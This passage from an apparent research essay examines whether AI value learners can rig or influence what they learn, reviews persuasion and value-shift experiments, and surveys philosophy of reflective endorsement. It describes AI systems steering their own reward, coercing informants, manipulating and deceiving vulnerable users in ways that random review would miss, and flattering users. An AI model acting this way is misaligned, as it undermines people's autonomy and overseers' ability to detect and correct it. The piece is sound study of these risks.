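- Ask a guard at random straight away and accept the answer.
- Work out which guard is honest, and once certain, ask that guard and accept the answer.
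- Write "cake" or "death" on the ground, whichever is easier to provide, and accept what is written there.

Of the three options, asking at random is the only one that is proper learning. Writing on the ground is plainly rigging. Finding the honest guard first is not proper learning either, although it looks more careful than asking at random.

Suppose the system is nearly sure that the red guard is honest and expects that guard to say "cake", but death would be much easier to provide. The system has to accept the answer only once it is certain which guard is honest, so it can avoid doing so by not investigating further. A more powerful system could use the delay to take control of the honest guard and force the answer "death".

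A system that asks a random guard and hears "cake" learns that either the guard is honest and people prefer cake, or the guard is lying and people prefer death. This rules out half the possibilities, and the learning process is proper in the sense that the system could not influence which half. But the system then treats the answer as true, so it pursues the wrong goal whenever it asks the liar, which is half the time.

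### How the two conditions relate

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Whatever the system plans to do, the probability it expects to assign to each environment after gathering evidence equals the probability it assigns now. So if the environment determines the reward function, the system's plans can't change the expected reward function.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same probability of each observation and the same expected reward function after every history. The same behaviour is also optimal under both processes.

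The example of the child who thinks that each parent's answer is an independent coin toss shows how the proof works. The child starts with an equal mixture of two reward functions, ½B + ½D. Hearing "banker" changes this to B, a shift of ½B − ½D, and hearing "doctor" changes it to D, the opposite shift. The proof assigns each environment the starting mixture plus the shifts for both parents' answers, including the answer that the child never hears. If both would say "banker", the result is 1½B − ½D, and if they would disagree, the shifts cancel and the result is ½B + ½D. A child who hears "banker" from the mother doesn't know what the father would have said, but his answer is equally likely to add or subtract the same shift, so the average result is B. The general proof adds up such shifts over every possible course of action, and unriggability guarantees that the unseen ones average to zero.

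*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* makes the same point with a ghost that has already decided on the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child would hear "banker" and "doctor" equally often with or without the ghost. But suppose the child first reads the mother's diary and learns that she favours banking. Without the ghost, she is now more likely than the father to say "banker", so the child can steer the answer by choosing to ask her. If the ghost is there, reading its diary would change what the child expects from both parents equally. An unriggable process that isn't uninfluenceable therefore depends on a balance of probabilities that new information will usually upset.

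Armstrong had found a similar weakness in conservation of expected ethics. Suppose the cake-or-death agent will be able to produce three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which will be easier. It expects to score 1.5. If a reliable source were about to tell it that the harder option is the moral one, its expected score would drop to 1, so it would try not to hear. The average probability of the cake goal is 50% throughout, so the agent still meets the condition. Armstrong therefore required the average probability to stay the same given any fact, such as cake being the easier option. He didn't know how to build an agent that satisfied this requirement and thought it might be too strong.

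A learning process can be unriggable and still be open to manipulation, as a chess example shows. A coin toss will decide whether the system plays white or black, and the system will earn reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it earns reward if its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because the chance of being rewarded for a white win is still 50%, as is the chance for a black win. The system will reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

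The converse theorem doesn't help with this, because the uninfluenceable process it supplies has the same best behaviour. A system using that process would also reverse its reward and lose on purpose. The construction works by treating how the coin would land after a reversal and how it would land otherwise as two separate facts about the environment. Whether a process counts as uninfluenceable therefore depends on which environments the designer considers possible, and manipulation can look like learning if those include strange enough ones.

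### Giving up reward for certain

A riggable learner can make choices that are worse under every reward function it might end up with. Take the child whose mother will say "banker" and whose father will say "doctor". Being a banker is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, and being a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor's. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the score by 1 under both. The full scores are as follows.

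| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| By the banker's reward function | 9 | 10 |
| By the doctor's reward function | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father scores higher under both reward functions. But if the child asks the mother, the banker's reward function applies and gives a score of 9, while if the child asks the father, the doctor's applies and gives a score of 1. So the child asks the mother, and this would remain the best plan until the penalty for asking her reached 9.

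Armstrong and colleagues prove that when an unriggable learner follows its best policy, no other policy is certain to do better under every candidate reward function. If one were, then for each candidate there would be a number between the other policy's worst result and the supposed best policy's best result. Because the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same expected reward function, and so to the same average of these numbers. The other policy would score above that average and the supposed best policy below it, so the supposed best policy would not be the best.

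If a learning process is riggable, its candidate reward functions can always be relabeled so that the learner gives up reward for certain. Every riggable process has a point where two actions, X and Y, lead to different expected reward functions. The proof replaces the candidates with new ones that all score Y one point higher than X. The reward function expected after X gives X a score of 1 and Y a score of 2, while the one expected after Y gives X −1 and Y 0. The learner scores each action with the reward function expected after that action, so it compares 1 for X with 0 for Y and chooses X, even though every candidate scores Y higher.

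The theorem doesn't mean that every riggable system will throw reward away, since its actual reward functions may not be arranged like this. But nothing in the learning process prevents that loss, so safety would depend on which reward functions the system happened to be considering.

### Using the answer people would have given

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, a system must maximise a reward function written on a note in an envelope. If the target is the reward function somebody wrote an hour ago, the system can only find out what the note contains. If the target is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the system can write the note itself. To remove this influence, they make the target what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the system on. The system could still write its own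 note, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

The designer picks a default policy and sets the learning target to what the original learning process would have concluded if the system had followed that policy. In each environment, this target is fixed whatever the system actually does. In the example of the guards, the target becomes what the honest guard would have answered if the system had asked at once, so threatening the guard later or delaying the question no longer helps.

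Armstrong and colleagues tested the repair in a small simulated grid. A learner could go north to some money, worth 10 to a banker, or south to a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each step cost 0.1. The father stood one square away and the mother two. The default policy went straight to the mother, so the repaired learner treated her answer as correct. The ordinary learner accepted the first answer either parent gave, and if it asked neither, its target remained an even mixture of the two reward functions. The table gives the values of the best policies. The last two columns use the mother's answer as the standard.

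| What the learner believes | What the ordinary learner does | Its own estimate | Its actual score | Repaired learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
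| The parents agree on an unknown answer | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner can already predict the mother's answer, but it walks to her anyway because its target won't change until it hears her. In the second, it avoids asking a question whose answer it also knows. The repaired learner acts on the predicted answer in both cases. These results show that the repair removes the incentive to steer. But the mother's answer is the standard only because the designers chose it, so whether she was the right person to ask remains open.

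The same difficulty arises with people. If the system uses what they would have said at once, the result is close to the initial-preference rule, including its lock-in. If it uses what they would have said after a year without the system, the result is closer to the Natural Shifts rule, and the system has to estimate what would have happened in that year. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a designer would have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely in advance. If people can modify the learning process while the system is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious drawback, because one reason to keep people involved was to let them correct the system.

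Armstrong's 2015 paper offers a different repair, which lets a system's goals change while keeping the system indifferent to the change. When the system switches from an old reward function u to a new one v, the designer subtracts the score the system expects under v and adds the score it would have expected if it had kept u. If it expected 10 from u and expects 4 from v, its total is v − 4 + 10, which averages 10. If v were easier and the system expected 40 from it, the total would be v − 40 + 10, which also averages 10. The system therefore gains nothing by encouraging the switch, preventing it, or influencing which new goal it gets.

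But a system that doesn't care whether it learns has no reason to maintain the mechanism that updates its goals, and it might build other systems without one. It would also sacrifice anything it will value after its goal changes for a tiny gain under its present goal. Armstrong suggests adding a preference for learning. This would bring back some incentive to steer what the system learns, but designers could at least calculate how strong that incentive is.

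### Engineered fanatics and yes-men

When a system can change people, the units the designer uses to measure their possible goals can determine how it changes them. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* considers a system that earns points on a candidate reward function only if the person agrees to it. Suppose one candidate for a town rewards gardens and the other rewards statues, and the system could earn 10 points on gardens or 6 on statues. If the residents want gardens and nobody can change their minds, the system will plant gardens. Tripling every statue score makes no difference, because the residents haven't agreed to statues.

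If the system can change the residents' minds, it will prefer residents who want whatever it can score most highly on. With the original numbers, it would turn them into garden fanatics. With the statue scores tripled, statues would be worth 18, and it would create statue fanatics. Two designs that behave identically when people's preferences are fixed and known would therefore change people in different ways if given the power to do so. The units can also affect what a system does if it has to act while still uncertain about people's preferences, as with the first cake-or-death agent, for which three deaths outweighed one cake.

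The post suggests using this as a test for manipulation. A designer could rescale the candidates and check whether people would end up with different values. If they would, the system is probably shaping people to suit its scores. The test should detect a system that turns people into fanatics, but a system might instead turn them into yes-men who agree to whatever it suggests. Yes-men would be useful to the system under almost any scaling, since it could get them to agree to whichever goal was easiest. People would then end up the same each time, so the test would not detect that the system had taken away their ability to disagree.

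### Smiles and fixed facts

One objection is that an uninfluenceable learner may still have an incentive to manipulate people. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a reader imagines a system whose reward function counts how much its human teacher smiles. The learning process gives this reward function a probability of 1 whatever happens, so the system can't influence what it learns. But it can still get more reward by injecting the teacher with a drug that causes smiling.

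The definitions allow this because they concern only how a system arrives at its reward function, and the post treats what to learn as a later question. But the objection also shows that a designer can pass the test by relabelling. The real-time rule, which led the system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, is a single fixed way of scoring histories. If the designer makes it the only possible reward function, the system has nothing left to learn, and the process is trivially uninfluenceable. The system will still change Bob, because his preferences now count as part of the world it scores.

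The commenter would add constraints that treat the teacher's mind separately from the rest of the environment, so that a system has no incentive to pursue its goals by influencing the teacher. The commenter also recommends examining the system's actual environment before trying to design better learning. For the forum bot, that could mean allowing it to send only the fixed message.

Defenders of the standard methods can reply that these methods already avoid rigging. Inverse reinforcement learning, assistance games and the film-viewer model of Abdel Sadek and colleagues all treat a person's true preferences as fixed before the system acts. A system that plans with such a model has no reason to try to change those preferences, which is an advantage over a system that aims for whatever people will later say they want.

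But it avoids the incentive by assuming that preferences can't change. If the system's recommendations gave the film viewer a new taste for documentaries, the system would infer that the viewer had liked them all along.

Some preferences may also not exist yet. Someone who has never considered living for three hundred years may have no settled view for the system to find. There may still be a fact about how she would want to think it over, which the system could learn instead. But if the system then helps her think, its choice of what to tell her can affect her conclusion. To prevent that, the designer would have to use the conclusion she would have reached without the system, which may be less well informed.

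## Evidence that preferences shift and that AI systems shift them

The formal results show what can go wrong if preferences change and a system can influence how, but they don't show how often either happens. Researchers have measured how steady people's answers are and how far a conversation with an AI system moves them. Different studies measured beliefs about facts, attitudes to a particular policy or act, stated preferences between two options, or basic values such as achievement, security and concern for others, which guide choices in many situations. Attitudes clearly move, but the evidence that AI systems change basic values is much weaker, and the one change that researchers measured directly was brief.

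### How steady people's answers are

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026), laypeople chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the years of life they stood to gain, how many children depended on them and any violent crimes they had committed. Participants answered 60 of these questions per session, in up to five sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared twice in every session, with the facts reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, the analysis covers the 404 who passed every attention check and finished at least three sessions.

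On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would depart from their more common answer at most half the time, so 20% is high. *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) also found, in a smaller study with ten sessions, that models fitted to different sessions made different predictions about the same person.

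Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes were more than random noise, because people changed their answers more often when they found a question hard, weighed more factors or took longer to decide. But the Boltzmann rule predicts the first of these patterns even for someone whose preferences never change. With β set to 1, a person who values one patient 3 units above the other will choose that patient 95% of the time. If the gap is half a unit, the choice is harder and the figure falls to 62%, so the person's answers will vary more when the question is repeated.

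The pattern of answers over time is better evidence of real change. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models agreed about new pairs of patients. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Steady noise wouldn't explain this decline, because it would cause as much disagreement after two days as after ten.

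The researchers also tested how this affects an AI system that learns from the answers. For 153 people, both the repeated answers and the fitted models were in the less steady half of the group. Predictors trained on each person's own answers were wrong about 16 percentage points more often for these people than for the 147 who were steadier on both measures. Noise could explain that gap, since inconsistent answers are hard to predict whatever their cause. But for the less steady group, the predictors also got worse as more questions passed since training. This trend was statistically significant for predictors trained on the first, third or fourth session and narrowly missed significance for the second.

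Some of the steadier people changed in a different way, relying more and more on the factor that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired, in which case a learner should probably ignore the change, or working out what they really thought, in which case it should follow the change. Keswani and colleagues conclude that records of choices can't show which explanation is right for an individual, because they don't include the person's reasons.

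Interviews can supply some of those reasons. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) describes two participants who were asked to explain their view on whether a patient's dependants should matter, and changed it as they did so. This looks like a change of mind, since it came from thinking about their reasons.

In these studies, people's stated preferences about hypothetical choices changed over days. The studies don't show that anyone's basic values changed, and no AI system was trying to influence the answers.

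### How far a conversation moves people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, that tested whether AI systems can persuade people better than skilled humans can. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a partner and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

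The human persuaders included 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade by providing information. The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale.

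| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems therefore moved people by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of humans. Then 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but this didn't improve their results significantly. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers slowed it down, so that it wrote about 55 words per message and took around a minute and a half to reply.

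The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can fit into a conversation. At full speed it made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down, and each group of persuaders' average number of claims closely predicted how persuasive the group was. Much of the change in attitude may therefore be a change in belief, as when the woman with the umbrella started reading the forecast.

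Persuasion may not improve people's beliefs the way the forecast improved hers. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. A value learner that asked participants after the conversation what they wanted could pursue a preference based on a false claim, even though their underlying values hadn't changed.

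Conversations can also change what people do, at least when little money is at stake. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Changes in behaviour and changes in attitude don't always go together. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation style, and found that the combinations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. A system could therefore get someone to sign a petition without much affecting how strongly they support its cause. A learner that infers preferences from actions would then overestimate how much that person cares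 about the cause.

### How long the shifts last

A shift in preferences matters more the longer it lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect of a political conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

The effects in the 2026 experiments had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but its results held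 up when they adjusted for who came back. One conversation can therefore leave a small change in attitude for months. It is still unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase it.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people in Hong Kong rated eight acts from 1 ("not immoral at all") to 9 ("extremely immoral"). One act was a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. Participants discussed four of the acts for five minutes each with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

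Ratings that the chatbot tried to lower averaged 7.5 before the conversation, 7.0 straight after it and 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings it tried to raise, analysed for 26 people, averaged 3.2, 4.4 and 4.7 at the same three points. The average for acts that nobody discussed barely changed.

But the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer again. Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at undiscussed acts that people had first rated above 5. Those ratings hadn't moved after five minutes, which supports an immediate effect of the chatbot. Two weeks later they had fallen too, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same, so the gap narrowed. Teng and colleagues take the steady ratings as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but some of the drop measured at two weeks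 would probably have happened without the chatbot. The chatbot's overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts was also no longer detectable by then.

The study's title refers to moral values, but the study measured something closer to attitudes towards particular acts. Someone who thinks of an excuse for a manager who promotes a relative can become more lenient about him while still caring about fairness as much as before.

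Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured basic values more directly, with a standard questionnaire in which people rate how much they resemble short descriptions. The researchers compared how much weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, with how much they gave to social ones, such as security and concern for others. The 200 American participants wrote advice on three real dilemmas and filled in part of the questionnaire after each. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where one's partner was happy.

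Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The AI had instructions to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Those who talked with an AI shifted towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers on a six-point scale, a small to medium effect. After the third dilemma, which involved no AI, the differences between them and the readers were close to zero.

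A conversation can change which values people emphasise even if the AI is instructed to stay neutral, but this change faded within a session that typically lasted half an hour. The AI may not have caused all of it, because the conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading and gave people more time to think. Rahman and colleagues explain that people's overall ranking of values usually changes over years, while the values on their mind at a given moment depend more on the situation. They also cite an earlier 30-minute exercise, designed to change people's values, whose effects on reported values were still detectable four weeks later.

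Even a temporary shift in preferences could affect what a value learner learns, depending on when it collects feedback. If a company collects ratings immediately after a conversation, the ratings will reflect whatever the conversation brought to mind. Discarding old ratings helps with slow changes in preference but would make this problem worse.

None of these experiments showed that an AI system had lastingly changed anyone's basic values. None measured people's wish to go on living or followed them through years of daily AI use. A two-point shift in someone's view of a policy is weak evidence of how hard it would be to make them stop minding death. The results also don't show that such a change is impossible, and an experiment that tried to produce it would be hard to justify ethically.

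### What training on approval produces

The persuasive AI systems in these experiments had instructions to change people's minds. A system whose training gives it an incentive to influence people could do the same without instructions.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

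Such selective behaviour would be easy to miss. If only 2% of users ever received manipulative answers, a company that reviewed 50 conversations chosen at random would have a 36% chance of finding none of those answers. An average score over all users would also look normal.

This experiment shows that an incentive to win approval can be enough to produce manipulation, which the formal models had only predicted. But the users were simulated, so no real person's beliefs, attitudes or values changed. A model can also win approval without changing what people want, for example by telling them that they are right.

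A milder case occurred outside the laboratory in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model was flattering them and endorsing poor ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later said that several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in trials with users before its release, although some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was off.

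The episode shows that real approval ratings can contribute to flattery in a widely used product. It doesn't show that the flattery changed what users believed or wanted, since nobody measured their preferences before and after. It also involved several changes at once, so the effect of the ratings alone is uncertain.

These two cases date from 2024 and 2025, so they don't show how often newer models flatter or manipulate people. The experiment by Rahman and colleagues used models from 2026. Participants rated the AI on qualities such as likeability and trustworthiness, but these ratings didn't significantly predict how far the participants' values had shifted. This is limited evidence that training a model to earn higher ratings wouldn't particularly reward shifting people's values. But with only 150 people in the comparison, the researchers could have missed a modest link that training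 on millions of ratings could exploit.

### What constant influence could add up to

Experiments on single conversations don't show what happens when people consult an assistant every day for years. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) explore this in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* with a mathematical model of a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. They worry that assistants might keep people's values from changing.

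Each user in the model has values V, and the assistant has an estimate of them, M. A third quantity, E, stands for the values that would serve the user best in present conditions. For a single user, leaving out the influence of friends and random exploration, the changes at each step are

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M).

In the first equation, the assistant pulls the user towards its estimate, M, with strength α, while experience pulls the user towards E with strength w. In the second, the assistant updates M at rate λ. Because M is built from the user's past values, the assistant always pulls the user back towards those values.

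Suppose conditions change steadily, so that E moves a distance v at each step. The user eventually trails E by v(α + λ)/(λw). With the model's standard settings of v = 0.002, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, a user whose assistant has no influence (α = 0) trails by 0.04. The distance is 0.08 if α is 0.1, and 0.24 if α is 0.5.

The distance between the user's values and the assistant's estimate of them settles at v/λ, which is 0.02 in all three cases. The user therefore cannot tell from the assistant's fit that it is holding them back. In the model, people stop using an assistant only when it no longer matches their values, so they keep using this one. After a very large and sudden change in conditions, simulated populations with strongly influential assistants remained badly adapted and kept relying on those assistants.

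This would be a form of lock-in, even though the assistant never stops learning. Faster learning reduces it. If α is 0.1, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the user's lag from 0.08 to 0.048, which is close to the lag with no influence.

The model uses no data about real people, and its main result follows from the assumption that assistants pull each user towards that user's past values. Rahman and colleagues found instead that three separate AI models moved people in roughly the same direction, towards personal values that they had initially ranked below social ones. Flattery might fit the assumption better, because an assistant that keeps agreeing with people could reinforce what they already think.

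The model also counts any delay in adapting as a loss, because E is defined as the set of values that works best. If a society were adopting worse norms, an assistant that slowed people's adaptation could protect them. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary, but their measure of success doesn't count it as a benefit. The persuasion experiments can't supply a realistic value for α, because they tracked the effect of a few conversations, while α should reflect the effect of constant use.

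## Whether a person's endorsement on reflection settles the matter

A value learner could set aside preferences that come from a passing mood or a persuasive conversation, and follow only those that people would approve of after informed and careful thought. This approval, called reflective endorsement, seems to separate an ex-smoker who is glad to have quit from someone who has fallen for a scam. But the person reflecting is the same person whose preferences were changed, and a thorough enough change also affects how that person reflects.

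### Three ways to find out what people endorse

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), drew attention to second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A smoker has a first-order desire for a cigarette and may have a second-order desire not to want one. Frankfurt compared two drug addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to determine what he does, so when the craving leads him to take the drug, it moves him against his will. The willing addict is happy with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded.

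Frankfurt drew his distinction to explain free will, but a value learner could use it to decide which desires to serve. The learner would consider all of a person's desires, find out which ones the person wants to act on, and serve only those. It would then help the unwilling addict quit and keep the willing addict supplied with drugs.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis added a condition about how well the person understands the options. He took valuing something to mean desiring to desire it, and held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, meaning after imagining it as fully as possible. To find out whether a quiet life by the sea is a value for someone, a learner would start with her present dispositions, have her imagine that life in full detail, and record whether she then wanted to want it. Lewis allowed that dispositions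 might differ between people, so the same life could be a value for some and not for others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies the idea to everyone at once, as a goal for a very powerful AI system. The system takes the minds of all living people as input and predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It then acts on the wishes they would broadly share, giving more weight to objections than to approval. Yudkowsky intended this as a starting point that people's extrapolated wishes could replace.

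In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who understood what Fred wanted would hand him box B. This only corrects for a mistaken belief. Predicting what people would want if they had grown up further together is much more ambitious, because their values would change too.

### Approval before the change

Designers could ask a person to endorse a change before or after it happens, or consider what an imagined adviser who knows the person's life both with and without the change would endorse. Asking beforehand has the advantage that the change can't have produced the answer. Asked beforehand, Bob would have refused the conspiracy theories, and the unwilling addict would accept treatment.

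But requiring prior approval would also block changes that most people consider good. The willing addict would refuse treatment, although he might be grateful for it five years later. A nine-year-old who finds books boring can't yet want to be a reader for the reasons she will discover by reading. If her teachers needed her approval, they could develop only the interests she already wished she had.

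Adults face a similar problem when they decide whether to have a child. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that such decisions don't fit the usual theory of rational choice, in which people weigh how good each outcome would be by how likely it is. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell, 2023) distinguishes experiences that teach people what something is like when they couldn't have known otherwise, such as tasting a durian, from experiences that change what people value. Having a child can do both, so a woman who decides against it may be rejecting a life she can't picture and judging it by values she wouldn't have if she were living it.

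Richard Pettigrew argues that people can treat their own future values as one more unknown. Suppose a woman deciding whether to have a child learns from other parents that she has a 70% chance of coming to value parenthood at 90 and a 30% chance of valuing it at 20. Its expected value is then 69, which she can compare with 60 for staying childless. This calculation makes her endorsement of a choice better informed, but she must still decide how much her future values should count. An AI assistant that chooses which parents she hears from can also influence her 70% estimate.

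Pettigrew works out how much a person values each outcome from her choices between gambles. Suppose the best outcome scores 10 and the worst scores 0. If she is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst, the third outcome scores 7.5. Randell objects that risk can be part of what makes an experience worth having, as it is for mountaineers, who wouldn't value the same climb in the same way if it were safe. For such experiences, a person's willingness to gamble doesn't accurately measure how much she values the outcome.

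### Approval after the change

People who have been through a change know what the new life is like, so their approval seems better informed, but the change itself may have caused that approval. Suppose 100 people become parents and 85 are glad they did, while another 100 take a pill that makes them indifferent to their friends and glad to have taken it. A learner that ranked changes by later approval would rank the pill above parenthood, because all 100 pill-takers would approve. It would also give higher scores to treatments that altered people's judgement more thoroughly.

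Asking for a deeper kind of approval does not help either. A drug could create both a craving and the second-order desire to keep it, making anyone a willing addict. Someone who had lost the fear of death in this way might not want it back. In *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, Dorsey (2018) considers a theory that counts only the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and rational, and replies that one could imagine a pill that alters those preferences too.

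Later disapproval is more useful evidence than later approval. If a person who has lived with a change still wants it undone, that is evidence against the change, because the person rejects it even with the preferences it produced. But the absence of regret proves little. Requiring approval both before and after, as Pettigrew proposed for nudges, would rule out the friendship pill, but it would also rule out changes that lead the bored child to enjoy books or free the willing addict from addiction.

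### An adviser who knows both lives

To avoid relying on either the earlier or the later self, one could imagine an adviser who knows what parenthood is like and also remembers what was good about life without children. Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) gives a version of this idea, in which a person's good is what a fully informed version of that person would want their actual self to want.

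In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubted that one adviser could know both lives well enough to compare them. Some lives, such as that of a person who has never imagined leaving a small religious community, depend on not knowing the alternatives. An adviser who remembers living in a city can't experience the community as that person does. If the adviser forgets each life before trying the next and recovers all the memories at the end, someone still needs values to weigh those memories.

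In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) asks why fully informed versions of a person should agree at all. He describes a man who will wish he were single if he marries and wish he were married if he stays single. If the bachelor wants to be married only if he would still want it afterwards, telling him that he wouldn't enjoy marriage might settle the matter. But if he believes that marriage is sacred, his ideal doesn't depend on his continuing to hold it, just as someone can want to be honest in old age even if they no longer care about honesty by then.

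A philosopher could guarantee agreement by stipulating that ideal advisers want only what is objectively worth wanting. Bykvist points out that the advisers would then be redundant. A life would be good because it was worth wanting, and a value learner would need another way to find out what was worth wanting.

### Whether unstable preferences can set a standard

Bykvist also argues that two natural ideas about preferences and well-being contradict each other. In the table, a positive number means a person likes a life as a whole, a negative number means she dislikes it, and zero means she is indifferent.

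| The life she actually leads | Her attitude to life A | Her attitude to life B |
|---|---|---|
| Life A | 0 | −2 |
| Life B | 8 | 6 |

Whichever life she leads, she rates A 2 points above B, which suggests that A is better for her. But a life also seems good for someone if she would like it while leading it. By that standard, B is good for her, because she would rate it 6 while leading it, and A isn't, because she would rate it 0 while leading it. A life that isn't good for her can't be better for her than one that is, so we have to reject one of these two ideas.

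He gives up the idea that preferring one life to another makes the preferred life better. In his view, we should compare her attitude to A if she leads A, which is 0, with her attitude to B if she leads B, which is 6. How she would feel about a life she never leads is irrelevant. B is therefore better, even though she would rank A higher while living it.

Following a person's comparisons between lives can also lead in a circle. Bykvist describes someone with three possible lives. In the first, she ranks them 3, 1, 2 from best to worst; in the second, 1, 2, 3; and in the third, 2, 3, 1. When she compares life 1 with life 2, she prefers life 1 whichever of the two she is living. In the same way, she prefers life 2 to life 3, and life 3 to life 1. If such preferences determined which life was better, each life would be worse than one of the others, so none would be best.

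Bykvist's solution lets us compare lives without choosing a neutral judge, but it offers little protection against a system that can change how people judge their lives. If a person would rate her life 80 without a pill and 95 with it, the comparison favours the pill. Bykvist counts only preferences that are rational, autonomous and authentic, so he could refuse to count the 95. The decision would then depend on what makes a preference authentic, which his comparison doesn't explain. He also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, but a pill would change them partway through.

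### Getting what one wants or wanting what one gets

A preference is satisfied when the world matches it. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* explains that one can therefore bring about a match by changing either the world or the preference. Dorsey asks whether theories that base well-being on preferences must be indifferent between the two. In his example, Faith, a respected Air Force pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last tests she needs, or take a pill that will permanently make her prefer to stay a pilot.

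Dorsey accepts that Faith would be equally well off either way, but thinks she has reason to become an astronaut and no reason to take the pill. The pill would make her want to be a pilot, and he holds that a desire that exists only because of an act can't justify that act. In his terms, taking the pill is neither prudent nor imprudent, but giving up the chance to be an astronaut is imprudent. Armstrong and colleagues' repair for learning systems is similar, since it ties the target to something the system's actions can't set.

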